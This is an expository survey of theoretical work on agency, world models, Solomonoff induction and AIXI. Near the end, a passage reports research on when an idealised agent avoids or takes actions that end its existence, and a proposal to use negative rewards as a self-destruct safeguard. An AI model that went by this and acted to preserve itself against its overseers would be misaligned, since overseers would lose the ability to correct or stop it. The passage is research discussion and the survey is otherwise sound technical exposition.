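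This differs from the Bayesian comparison of Orseau and colleagues, for whom the thermostat was a borderline case. Kenton and colleagues object that such a comparison uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may wrongly classify the stone in the pipe as an agent. A single choice between two options also provides little evidence for the comparison, because no description of that choice is much shorter than another. The causal test avoids both problems, but it requires experiments that may be impractical, such as redesigning the system under new conditions.

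Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals if, among other things, every agent chooses optimally after every change and breaks ties in a fixed way. They also assume that separate agents have separate goals. When a human and a robot share a goal, the procedure treats them as one agent.

### Frames of reference

Whether the thermostat passes the test depends on whether we include its designers in the model, and the test doesn't settle that choice. Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on which variables a modeller includes. Suppose someone draws a blueprint and builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or incorrect. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out only the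 blueprint, and the goal if the modeller leaves out only the readings.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition does not specify what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same causal model of a mouse and its cheese with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. In Kenton and colleagues' partial answer, a change to a mechanism lasts through all the trials from which the mouse can learn, while a change to an ordinary variable affects only one. But someone still has to decide what counts as one trial.

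*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this relativity to agency as a whole. It takes an account of agency by the cognitive scientists Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, divides it into four conditions, and argues that each holds only relative to a choice that the system itself does not determine. Together these choices form a frame of reference.

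- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. In a learning program, one can put the random number generator and most of the neural network on either side of the boundary, and even which policy is optimal can depend on where it goes.
- An agent is the source of its actions. A bird flaps its wings, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is merely pushed. Here Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' result that the choice of variables determines where a causal model contains a decision.
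- An agent has a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, which is the triviality problem again, and some further principle has to rule such goals out.
- An agent adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of the goal. A policy that assigns an action to each state gives different outputs in different states, but it always treats the same state in the same way. It is adaptive if any change of output counts, and fixed if only a change of rule does.

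The last condition is also a problem for the causal definition. If a policy specifies what to do after every possible history, even a learner never changes its policy, because the policy already covers anything it might learn. The mouse adapts its policy only if "policy" means a rule for a shorter period, such as a single trial.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and do not define a frame mathematically or give a proof. Refuting them would require a test for agency that gives the same verdict in every plausible frame without relying on any of them, or a feature of the system itself that singles out one frame. Showing that one condition is absolute would not be enough, since agency requires all four and the others could still vary between frames. Some verdicts may well be the same in every plausible frame. For example, if a stone in a field fails every plausible standard of adaptation,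 it is not an agent in any of those frames. Measuring agency could then still require a frame, but it would not follow that every verdict is arbitrary.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde had already argued in *Defining Agency* (2009) that a genuine agent does single out its own boundary. A robot counts as one thing because its parts are fixed together and its designer finds it useful to treat them as a unit, but a living cell distinguishes itself from its surroundings by sustaining itself. They reason that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would also be an agent and need another observer, and so on without end.

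The regress argument against Abel and colleagues is not convincing, because a frame can be a list of stipulations, and what follows from the list does not depend on who adopts it. But self-maintenance is still a serious candidate for a feature that singles out one frame. Using it would narrow the concept of agency, excluding thermostats and chess programs because they do nothing to keep themselves in existence.

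### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Agency might instead depend on having a model of the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from learned simulators to video generators. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it for an approximation of the probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. They prove that such a model can be extracted from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent.

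The agent receives a goal as an instruction. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of at most that depth, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible. For example, if the best policy succeeds with probability 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.72.

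The agent must be deterministic and see the whole state of its environment. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and probabilities that do not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. (This rules out the hidden states and irreversible mistakes that the general theory allows.) Write $p$ for any one of the true probabilities. For any $n$ above 1, the policy then determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ of it with

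$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.23 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000.

The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7, and the door closes itself afterwards. We ask the robot either to raise its left arm and then open the door at most $r$ times in ten pushes, or to raise its right arm and then open it more than $r$ times. The arm it raises first commits it to one of these goals. When $r$ is 6, the chance of success is 0.35 with the left arm and 0.65 with the right, so an optimal robot raises its right arm. When $r$ is 7, the chances are 0.62 and 0.38, so it raises its left. From this switch we can infer that the median number of openings is seven, so a push opens the door about seven times in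 ten. A robot with a positive failure rate may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

Levine pointed out that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals, but here the experimenter supplies the goals. The theorem requires a variety of goals, so it does not cover a thermostat that maintains one fixed temperature. It also does not cover an agent that cares only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such a short-sighted agent is optimal, its choices put no useful bound on any of the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

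Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extracted models still had low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that chose its arm by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

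In Cifuentes's extension to hidden states, the agent's policy reveals the transition probabilities between states even if all states look alike to the agent. To achieve the goals in this proof, an optimal agent can make an informed first choice and then move at random until it has met all the conditions, since there is no penalty for delay. It may succeed without knowing that it has. The policy reveals the agent's knowledge only because the goals refer to the hidden states. If they referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

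Richens and colleagues prove that the agent "contains" a model in the sense that its policy encodes one. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would.

### Attributed models and a system's own

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that, under strong assumptions, the theorem establishes only that the regulator's policy is deterministic, and that this "model" could be a rule that always gives the same action.

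Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every good regulator, but an observer has to supply the model. The observer first chooses which joint states of system and environment count as good. The system is a good regulator if there is a set of these good states that system and environment never leave once they are in it. In each internal state, the system then "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with that internal state.

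The thermostat qualifies. Suppose the room warms by a degree a minute with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off, and the thermostat switches off at 21 degrees and on at 19. The room stays between 19 and 21 if it starts at 19 or 20 with the heater on, or at 20 or 21 with the heater off. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes "19 or 20" while heating and "20 or 21" while idle. These beliefs change as a reasoner's might. Someone who believed "19 or 20" would expect 20 or 21 after a minute of heating, and would be certain of 21 after a reading of 21. The thermostat then switches to idle and believes "20 or 21", which is less precise but consistent with 21, and the theorem allows a system to forget.

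A doorstop qualifies too. It has only one internal state, so its single belief about the door never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. A system usually allows many interpretations, and they hold that the observer chooses among them, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. Richens and colleagues' method leaves the observer less freedom, because once the states, actions and goals are fixed, the estimates must lie close to the true probabilities.

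Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, aim to distinguish a model that an observer attributes to a system from the system's own dynamics. For agency, they require a loop in which the system compresses its microscopic details into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain those details. A Braitenberg vehicle, a simple machine with sensors wired to its motors, can look purposeful but has no such loop. The Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate the speed of a steam engine, has the constraint but not the compression. Horibe and Suzuki argue that large language models have both but are not agents, because their designers chose the objective. They count a bacterium as an agent because its organisation serves to maintain itself.

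Horibe and Suzuki propose detecting the difference by changing the environment and checking whether the system reorganises itself in ways that no fixed model of it predicts. The gut bacterium *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. When experimenters reversed the relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. But this change happened in a lineage over generations. If evolution counts as part of the bacterium, then the designers should arguably count as part of the thermostat, which would then reorganise as well. Horibe and Suzuki's distinction between self-generated and designed goals concerns a system's origin, and two systems with identical workings could have different origins.

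A more direct test is to intervene on the internal state. Richens and colleagues describe how researchers look for a representation of, say, a game board inside a neural network, alter it, and check whether the network then plays as if the board had changed. If it does, that is evidence that the network uses the representation, and neither a policy nor an observer's interpretation can provide such evidence. But they warn that the test has a circularity, because expecting the network to adapt sensibly to such changes is close to assuming that it has a causal model of the world.

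## Why are hypotheses about the world written as programs that need not halt?

An agent's model of the world could take almost any form, but a general theory needs one format for all its hypotheses. Hutter's theory uses programs and does not require them to halt. A good world model should never halt, because observations keep arriving and it has to predict each one. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a two-line Python program that prints zeros forever, which amounts to the hypothesis that one will only ever see zeros. Other programs eventually stop printing, either because they halt or because they get stuck in a loop that prints nothing. Ideally the theory would exclude these poor world models, but it keeps them because no algorithm can find them all.

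### Machines that cannot erase

The programs run on a monotone machine, an idealised computer defined in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011). It reads bits from an input tape, writes bits on an output tape, and uses a third tape for rough work. It can move only forwards on the input and output tapes, so it can never change a bit it has written. An observer can therefore check each bit against the world as soon as it appears.

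Suppose the bits on the input tape come from tossing a fair coin. Each machine $T$ then gives every finite string $x$ a probability $\lambda_T(x)$, the chance that its output starts with $x$. A machine that ignores its input and prints 010101… gives probability 1 to every beginning of that sequence. A machine that copies its input to its output gives each string of $n$ bits probability $2^{-n}$, so a deterministic machine can represent a hypothesis that involves chance, in this case that the world is a series of fair coin tosses.

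The probabilities that such a machine $\nu$ produces always have two properties. An output cannot start with both $x0$ and $x1$, and if it starts with either, it also starts with $x$. So, writing $\epsilon$ for the empty string,

$$\nu(\epsilon) \le 1, \qquad \nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$$

A function with this property is a semimeasure. If both lines hold with equality for every $x$, it is a probability measure. The difference $\nu(x) - \nu(x0) - \nu(x1)$ is the semimeasure loss at $x$, which here is the probability that the machine prints $x$ and then nothing more.

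The other property is that the probabilities are lower semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can approximate them from below. To estimate $\nu(x)$, the algorithm runs the machine on more and more finite inputs for more and more steps. Whenever an input of $\ell$ bits makes the machine print $x$, the algorithm adds $2^{-\ell}$ to the estimate, skipping inputs that extend one already counted. The estimate never falls, and it approaches the true value. But one never knows how far below the true value it still is, because an input that has not made the machine print $x$ after a billion steps may still do so later.

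This problem would disappear if no probability were missing. Hutter (2005) points out in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that the probabilities of all strings of a given length would then add up to one. Subtracting the low estimates for all the other strings from one would give a high estimate for $x$, and the computation could stop once the high and low estimates were close enough. With silent programs, only the low estimate is available.

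### The universal distribution

Some monotone machines can imitate all the others. The input to such a universal machine $U$ starts with a code $I(i)$ that identifies a machine $T_i$ and marks its own end, and $U$ then treats the rest of the input as $T_i$ would. The probability that $U$, fed with coin tosses, prints something that starts with $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

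The asterisk means that the output may continue after $x$. The sum runs over minimal programs, which are inputs just long enough to make $U$ print $x$. The term $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the probability that coin tosses produce a particular program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits. Ray Solomonoff proposed this universal distribution in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970.

Every program in the sum consists of a code followed by an input for the machine that the code identifies. Grouping the programs by code gives

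$$M(x) = \sum_{i} 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_{T_i}(x)$$

This is a Bayesian mixture in which shorter codes get more weight. Wood and colleagues prove that the two constructions produce the same set of distributions, except for the value at the empty string.

The word "program" therefore has two uses. In the sum over programs, $p$ includes the result of every coin toss and so determines the output, whereas in the mixture the program is $T_i$, a law that may be probabilistic. If the copying machine has a code of 5 bits, it adds $2^{-5} \times 2^{-n}$ to the probability of each string of $n$ symbols. We can treat it as one law with a weight of 1/32 or as many programs of $5+n$ bits. The same law can also have several codes, whose weights add up. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang notes that a hypothesis can therefore have a large weight without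 a short code, if it has enough long ones.

The mixture learns quickly when the world is simple. If a program of 100 bits prints the true sequence, then $M$ gives every beginning of that sequence a probability of at least $2^{-100}$. An agent that always guesses the more probable next symbol is then wrong at most 100 times, by the same doubling argument that limited an agent with 1,024 hypotheses to ten mistakes.

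### Three programs

A much smaller machine shows where the missing probability comes from. Suppose only three programs make it print anything.

| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 010101… forever |
| 010 | 1/8 | 01, then loops without printing |
| 011 | 1/8 | 0110, then halts |

All three programs print 01, so the probability of 01 is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. Only the alternating program prints 010, so 010 has probability 1/4. Only the halting program prints 011, so 011 has probability 1/8. After 01, the next symbol is 0 with probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2 and 1 with probability (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4. The remaining 1/4 is the looping program's share of the weight, since that program prints nothing after 01.

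If the next symbol is 0, only the alternating program still matches the observed symbols, and no probability is missing from then on. If it is 1, only the halting program still matches. That program predicts a 0 next with certainty, and after that 0 all the probability is missing. Either symbol rules out the looping program, because a program that has already stopped producing output can't match any new symbol.

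In the example with three short programs, we could delete the two that stop printing, and the alternating program would then predict 0 with certainty. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the measure mixture, which does the same for all programs by removing from $M$ the contributions of those that print only finitely many symbols. But an observer who has run program 010 for a year, and doesn't know that it loops, can't rule out that it will still print a 0 or a 1. The observer can only say that the next symbol is 0 with a probability between 1/2 and 3/4, and 1 with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2.

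In the universal distribution, some probability is missing after every string. Wood and colleagues prove this by taking any program that prints $x$ and putting in front of it the instruction "run what follows until it has printed this many symbols, then stop", with the length of $x$ filled in. If the instruction, including the length, takes 30 bits, then at least a fraction $2^{-30}$ of $M(x)$ is missing after $x$.

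### A list that cannot exist

Restricting the hypotheses to computable probability measures, which never lose any probability, is difficult because no algorithm can list them all. A mixture of them does exist, since there are only countably many, and the usual convergence theorems apply to it.

Suppose one could. Call the measures on the list $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$ and give $\mu_i$ the weight $2^{-i}$. Their mixture $\xi$ would be computable, because to find $\xi(x)$ to within a thousandth or so one needs only the first ten measures, as all the others together have a weight of 1/1,024. One could then construct a sequence that $\xi$ predicts badly at every step:

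1. Compute the probabilities that $\xi$ gives to 0 and to 1 as the next symbol. At least one of them is no more than 0.5, so a finite calculation can find a symbol whose probability is certainly below 0.6.
2. Make that symbol the next one in the sequence.
3. Repeat forever.

After $n$ steps, $\xi$ gives the sequence so far a probability below $0.6^n$. But these instructions are an algorithm, so the sequence is computable, and the measure that gives it probability 1 must be on the list. If that measure is tenth, for example, $\xi$ gives every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024. After 14 steps, however, the probability must be below $0.6^{14}$, or about 1/1,276. This is a contradiction, so no such list exists.

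Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind, known as diagonalisation, in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the general version, which shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, someone can compute each forecast and choose the other symbol, which produces a computable sequence that the predictor fails to learn.

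This is why no algorithm can filter out the silent programs, as Wyeth and Hutter concluded. All programs can be listed, so an algorithm that removed exactly those that fail to give proper probabilities would leave a list of all computable measures, which no algorithm can produce. The theory therefore has to consider all lower semicomputable semimeasures. One could list a smaller class of programs that are certain to keep printing, but the same construction would then produce a computable sequence that the mixture of that class never learns.

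### A list that does exist

Listing all the lower semicomputable semimeasures is much easier. We can write out every possible program text, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and treat each text as the description of a monotone machine. Whatever the machine does, its output probabilities form a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so we don't have to check any of the programs.

The list includes every lower semicomputable semimeasure, because each one comes from some machine, again apart from its value at the empty string. Icard (2017), in *Beyond Almost-Sure Termination*, gives a short proof for the related case of programs that print one finite word and halt. Suppose the estimate for the word "rain" rises to 1/4, then the estimate for "sun" rises to 1/2, then the estimate for "rain" rises to 3/8, and neither rises further. For each rise, the program reserves a new stretch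 of the line from 0 to 1, as long as the rise. "Rain" gets the stretch from 0 to 1/4, "sun" gets 1/4 to 3/4, and "rain" then gets 3/4 to 7/8. The program tosses coins to locate a random point on the line more and more precisely. Once the tosses have confined the point to a reserved stretch, the program prints the word for that stretch and halts. It prints "rain" with probability 3/8 and "sun" with probability 1/2. If the point lies in the last eighth, the program tosses coins forever, which represents the missing probability. For sequences that continue, the stretches for $x0$ and $x1$ have to lie inside those for $x$.

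Many semimeasures appear on this list more than once, which is harmless because their weights add up. The mixture of everything on the list is lower semicomputable, since one can run all the estimates in parallel and add them. So $M$ belongs to the class that it mixes. This causes no contradiction because the first step of the diagonal construction fails. That step needs a symbol whose probability is certainly below 0.6, which requires an upper bound on the probability of the string that the symbol completes, and rising estimates provide only lower bounds.

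Hutter remarks that the important property of a mixture is how close it is to being computable, and that belonging to its own class does not by itself make it better at predicting. He compares several kinds of computability, the weakest of which requires only that approximations eventually settle on the right value, possibly after rising and falling many times. Of the classes he compares, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest for which a distribution computable even in this weak sense can give every member a fixed share of the weight, as $M$ does. If the class includes every measure computable in the weak sense, the diagonal argument applies again.

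### What the predictor costs

To predict the next symbol, an agent needs a ratio such as $M(x1)/M(x)$. The estimates of both numbers rise as they improve, but the ratio of the estimates may rise or fall. Predictions from $M$ are therefore computable only in the weak sense.

Sterkenburg proves that the predictions of $M$ cannot have rising estimates. If they did, one could print 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed one half, then print a 0, and repeat. Each run of 1s would end, because $M$ learns any computable sequence, including one that has only 1s from some point on. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet $M$ would never learn it, because at each 0 it would have given a probability above one half to a 1.

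An agent that has to act by a deadline must stop improving its estimates at some point. Sterkenburg argues that if it follows a computable rule for when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and so fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg also asks why anyone who accepts an uncomputable predictor should not use the mixture of all computable measures, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The best reply is that one can approximate $M$ by running programs and watching what they print. Approximating the other mixture requires knowing which programs print forever, and in general running a program cannot confirm or refute that, however long it runs.

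*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* considers two standard objections to $M$, that it depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine and that it cannot be computed. For example, on one machine the shortest program consistent with ten zeros prints zeros forever, while on another it prints ones from then on. Defenders reply that predictions based on different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations to $M$ exist. Neth shows that the first reply does not extend to these approximations, since two of them need not converge with each other. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest that Solomonoff's work has arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal induction, but it has done so only for a reasoner with no limit on computation. A computable approximation may still predict well, but it lacks $M$'s guarantee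 of learning every computable sequence.

### AIXI's hypotheses

So far the programs only predict. To turn them into environments, give the machine another input tape that carries the agent's actions. The machine must print its percept for each step before it reads the next action, so that it cannot react to a choice the agent has not yet made. Write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability that the environment returns the percepts $e_1 \ldots e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1 \ldots a_t$. For every next action, the probabilities may again add up to less than before:

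$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \ge \sum_{e_{t+1}} \nu(e_{1:t+1} \,\|\, a_{1:t+1})$$

Functions that satisfy this condition are chronological semimeasures, and AIXI's hypothesis class contains all the lower semicomputable ones. AIXI's world model is a weighted mixture of these, and its policy is Bayes-optimal for that mixture. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the same class also provides a scale of intelligence, which scores an agent by its average reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI ranks highest on this scale by construction, and neither AIXI nor the scale is computable.

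*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) connects the separate tape for actions with AIXI's Cartesian picture of the world, in which AIXI predicts only its percepts and takes its actions as given.

Whether an environment stops producing output can now depend on the agent's actions. Suppose a program prints a reward of 1 each time the agent goes left, but loops forever without printing anything the first time the agent goes right. If the agent always goes left, the program predicts every reward correctly, and no observation will ever reveal that it can loop. The probability missing after "right" still affects the agent's plans, because AIXI compares the two actions before it takes either.

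### Thoughts that may not finish

Icard defends non-halting programs for a different purpose, modeling how people think. Some cognitive scientists model thinking as running a probabilistic program, such as a mental simulation of how objects will move. Such a program returns its answer when it halts, so researchers often allow only programs that halt with probability one. Icard argues that they should also allow programs that might never halt.

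In his example, a tortoise starts a race five units ahead of a hare and moves one unit per step. At each step the hare has a one-in-four chance of leaping forward by a random distance between one and seven units. Someone watching might simulate the race mentally to predict when the hare will catch up. The hare also averages one unit per step, so the tortoise's lead is a random walk with no trend, and the simulation ends with probability one. If the tortoise is even slightly faster, the lead tends to grow, and there is some chance that the simulation never ends.

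In practice the two versions are almost impossible to tell apart. When Icard ran the version that is certain to halt, about three quarters of the runs ended within 100 steps, but about one in ten thousand was still going after ten million. Anyone using either program would have to give up on some runs. The restriction is also hard to enforce. You can confirm that an ordinary program halts by waiting until it does, but no amount of waiting confirms that a random one halts with probability one. A learner who builds programs out of loops and simple arithmetic could easily write either version of the race, and would have no general way to keep only the one that is certain to halt.

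A description of an abstract procedure leaves out time limits, so the fact that a real mind always gives up eventually doesn't show that every mental program halts. Icard argues that if this fact were an objection, it would count equally against the programs that cognitive scientists already accept, because no brain could run those for an unlimited time either.

Allowing programs that need not halt causes a problem when the learner has to update on evidence. No probabilistic program can represent the universal distribution after it has been conditioned on data, because the required ratios no longer have rising estimates. Icard shows that this problem disappears if the prior over programs is computable and a computation that always finishes can check the evidence against each program, as with "the tortoise took at least 15 steps". His paper contains no experiments on people, so it does not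 show that anyone thinks with programs that may run forever, but it weakens the case for ruling out such programs in advance.

### Must the universe be a computer?

According to Wood and colleagues, people who use this class of hypotheses expect that a Turing machine can compute the environment or at least approximate it. Lang likewise derives the universal distribution by assuming that a program generates the world. But Lang doubts that the universe is really discrete and computed, and regards the distribution as a useful model.

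The assumption is weaker than it sounds because it allows for chance. The class includes the hypothesis of a fair coin, even though, with probability one, no program without random input can print the results of an endless series of tosses.

Even a world outside the class can be easy to predict. Suppose all programs that take no input are numbered, and a lamp flashes on day $n$ if program $n$ halts and stays dark otherwise. No algorithm can print the lamp's whole record. But a program can print the first million days if it is given how many of the first million programs halt. It runs all of them until that many have halted, and the rest never will. That number takes 20 bits, so an agent using $M$ guesses wrongly on at most 20 of those days, plus one for each bit of the program's fixed instructions.

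$M$ predicts some other worlds badly. If the next symbol is always the one to which $M$ assigns the lower probability, $M$ assigns the first $n$ symbols a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. But no hypothesis in the class predicts this sequence much better than tossing a coin, because for each hypothesis, $M$ assigns every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis assigns it.

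This suggests another way to justify using programs, which Sterkenburg examines. The statistician Mark Schervish observed that computability limits statisticians but, as far as he knew, not nature. One could therefore assume only that our methods of prediction are computable, make no assumption about nature, and recommend $M$ because it does almost as well as any of those methods in any world. This argument is weak because $M$ is not computable, so by the same assumption it is not one of our methods. $M$ would be included if we widened the range of methods to all those that correspond to lower semicomputable semimeasures, but Sterkenburg doubts that this is a natural account of what a method of prediction can be.

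Wyeth's more modest reason for using programs is that they serve mainly as building blocks. One can combine two programs into a third that uses one to predict the first hundred symbols and the other to predict the rest, or that tosses a coin to decide which to run. This makes it easy to construct a mixture that belongs to its own class. Wyeth thinks programs are useful in this way whether or not the universe, or even the mind, is computable.

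This is a good answer to the objection that the format presupposes a particular physics, but the convergence theorems still assume realizability. If what matters is how well the pieces fit together, one can also replace ordinary programs with pieces that fit together at least as well. Wyeth does so with programs that can consult a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

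## What should an agent expect when a hypothesis stops predicting?

AIXI's hypotheses include programs that may stop producing output, so its world model gives the possible next percepts a total probability below one. To plan, the agent needs some way to interpret the missing probability, called the semimeasure loss. It could treat the loss as the probability of its own death or as ignorance about what comes next. It could also treat the loss as a defect and scale up the percept probabilities so that they sum to one.

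The "perilous" environment, an example from Wyeth and Hutter's paper on value under ignorance, makes it easy to compare these options. Action 1 always pays a reward of 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a chance of 1/2 that the sequence of percepts ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. An agent that always takes action 1 therefore collects 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 gets its reward at step $t$ only if the sequence has survived $t$ risks, which has probability $2^{-t}$. If an ended sequence pays nothing more, this policy is worth

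$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = 2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots\right) = \tfrac23$$

so the safe policy is better.

This calculation credits the agent with every reward it receives before the end. The formula that writes out a Bayes-optimal agent's next action in full does not, because it multiplies the whole sum of rewards up to step $m$ by the probability of reaching step $m$. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* puts it, value in this older sense conditions on surviving forever. Always taking action 2 would then be worth nothing in the limit, since the sequence almost never lasts. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) introduced the recursive value function, which counts each reward as it arrives:

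$$V^\pi_\nu = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\sum_{h_{1:t}} \gamma_t r_t\,\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$$

Here $\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$ is the probability that the policy and the environment together produce the history through step $t$. The two formulas agree whenever no probability is missing.

### The end of the sequence as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death as the environment failing to return a percept. A policy needs a history that ends in a percept to produce an action, so the agent never acts again. The probability of death at a given step is the semimeasure loss at that step. This is the most literal interpretation of the hypotheses, because a program that computes everything an agent will ever perceive and then stops describes an agent whose life ends after its last percept.

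One could also model death as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues prove that if this percept carries a reward of zero, each policy's value is the same in both models, because neither zero rewards nor missing percepts add anything to the sum of rewards. An agent can therefore account for death without representing it explicitly.

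Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's preferences, but here it can, because the zero stays fixed. If we subtract 3 from each reward in the perilous environment, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always taking action 1 is then worth −2, while always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, mostly because the negative rewards soon stop, so the agent's preference reverses.

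Martin and colleagues prove a general result for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it, as long as some other action has a positive value. If every reward is negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. They tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, since an AI system with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They also admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

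The longer an agent that has to learn about its environment lives, the more confident it becomes that it will survive. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that predict the same percepts, except that under the risky one the sequence ends, meaning the agent dies, with probability 0.1 at each step. Each percept multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. After 20 percepts its weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.11, and the agent's estimate of the chance of dying at the next step has fallen from 5% to about 1%. Only death would be evidence for the risky hypothesis over the safe one, and a dead agent cannot update. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds shift toward safety in this way for any risky environment and its rescaled, safe counterpart, even if the risky one is true.

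However, the agent doesn't conclude that nothing can kill it. It never steps off a cliff it thinks is deadly, so its opinion of the cliff doesn't change.

Wyeth, in the post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, argues that an agent's death and the termination of its percept sequence can each occur without the other. Under the universal distribution, the sequence is likely to end after histories that have a short description. Some of these histories may involve the agent's destruction, but many will not. For example, "Stop after $2^{20}$ percepts" is a short instruction, but nothing need happen to the agent at that step.

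Conversely, AIXI may expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to stop. As a Cartesian agent, it can treat its own computer as another object in the environment, and a program can keep supplying percepts after that computer is gone, such as the darkness that broken sensors would report. AIXI may also predict that its actions will have no effect once its motors are destroyed. It could then plan sensibly around its own destruction without any missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter add that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

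### The end of the sequence as ignorance

AIXI can use programs to predict the universe without believing that the universe literally is one of them. On Wyeth's preferred interpretation, a program that stops printing has only stopped making predictions. This fits a view that Sterkenburg examines, in which the whole mixture is a method of pooling the advice of many forecasters. On that view, a program that stops printing is like a forecaster who gives no forecast for tomorrow, and it does not predict that the world will end.

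To turn this idea into a decision rule, Wyeth and Hutter need to specify which probabilities a semimeasure leaves open. Their construction is easiest to follow on the machine with three short programs, just after it has printed 01. The machine then continues with 010101… forever with probability 1/2, prints 10 and halts with probability 1/4, and prints nothing more with probability 1/4.

1. Consider finite and infinite continuations together. The probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 now add up to one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that any semimeasure $\nu$ that gives the empty string probability one corresponds to exactly one probability measure $P$ of this kind. The value $\nu(x)$ is the total that $P$ gives to everything beginning with $x$, and the semimeasure loss at $x$ is the probability that $P$ gives to $x$ and nothing more.
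2. Extend $\nu$ to sets of infinite sequences. A finite string counts towards a set only if all its infinite continuations belong to that set. The set of sequences that begin with 0 gets 1/2, and the set of those that begin with 1 gets 1/4. The set of all sequences gets 1, which is more than the sum of its two halves. The silent program counts towards the whole set and towards neither half.
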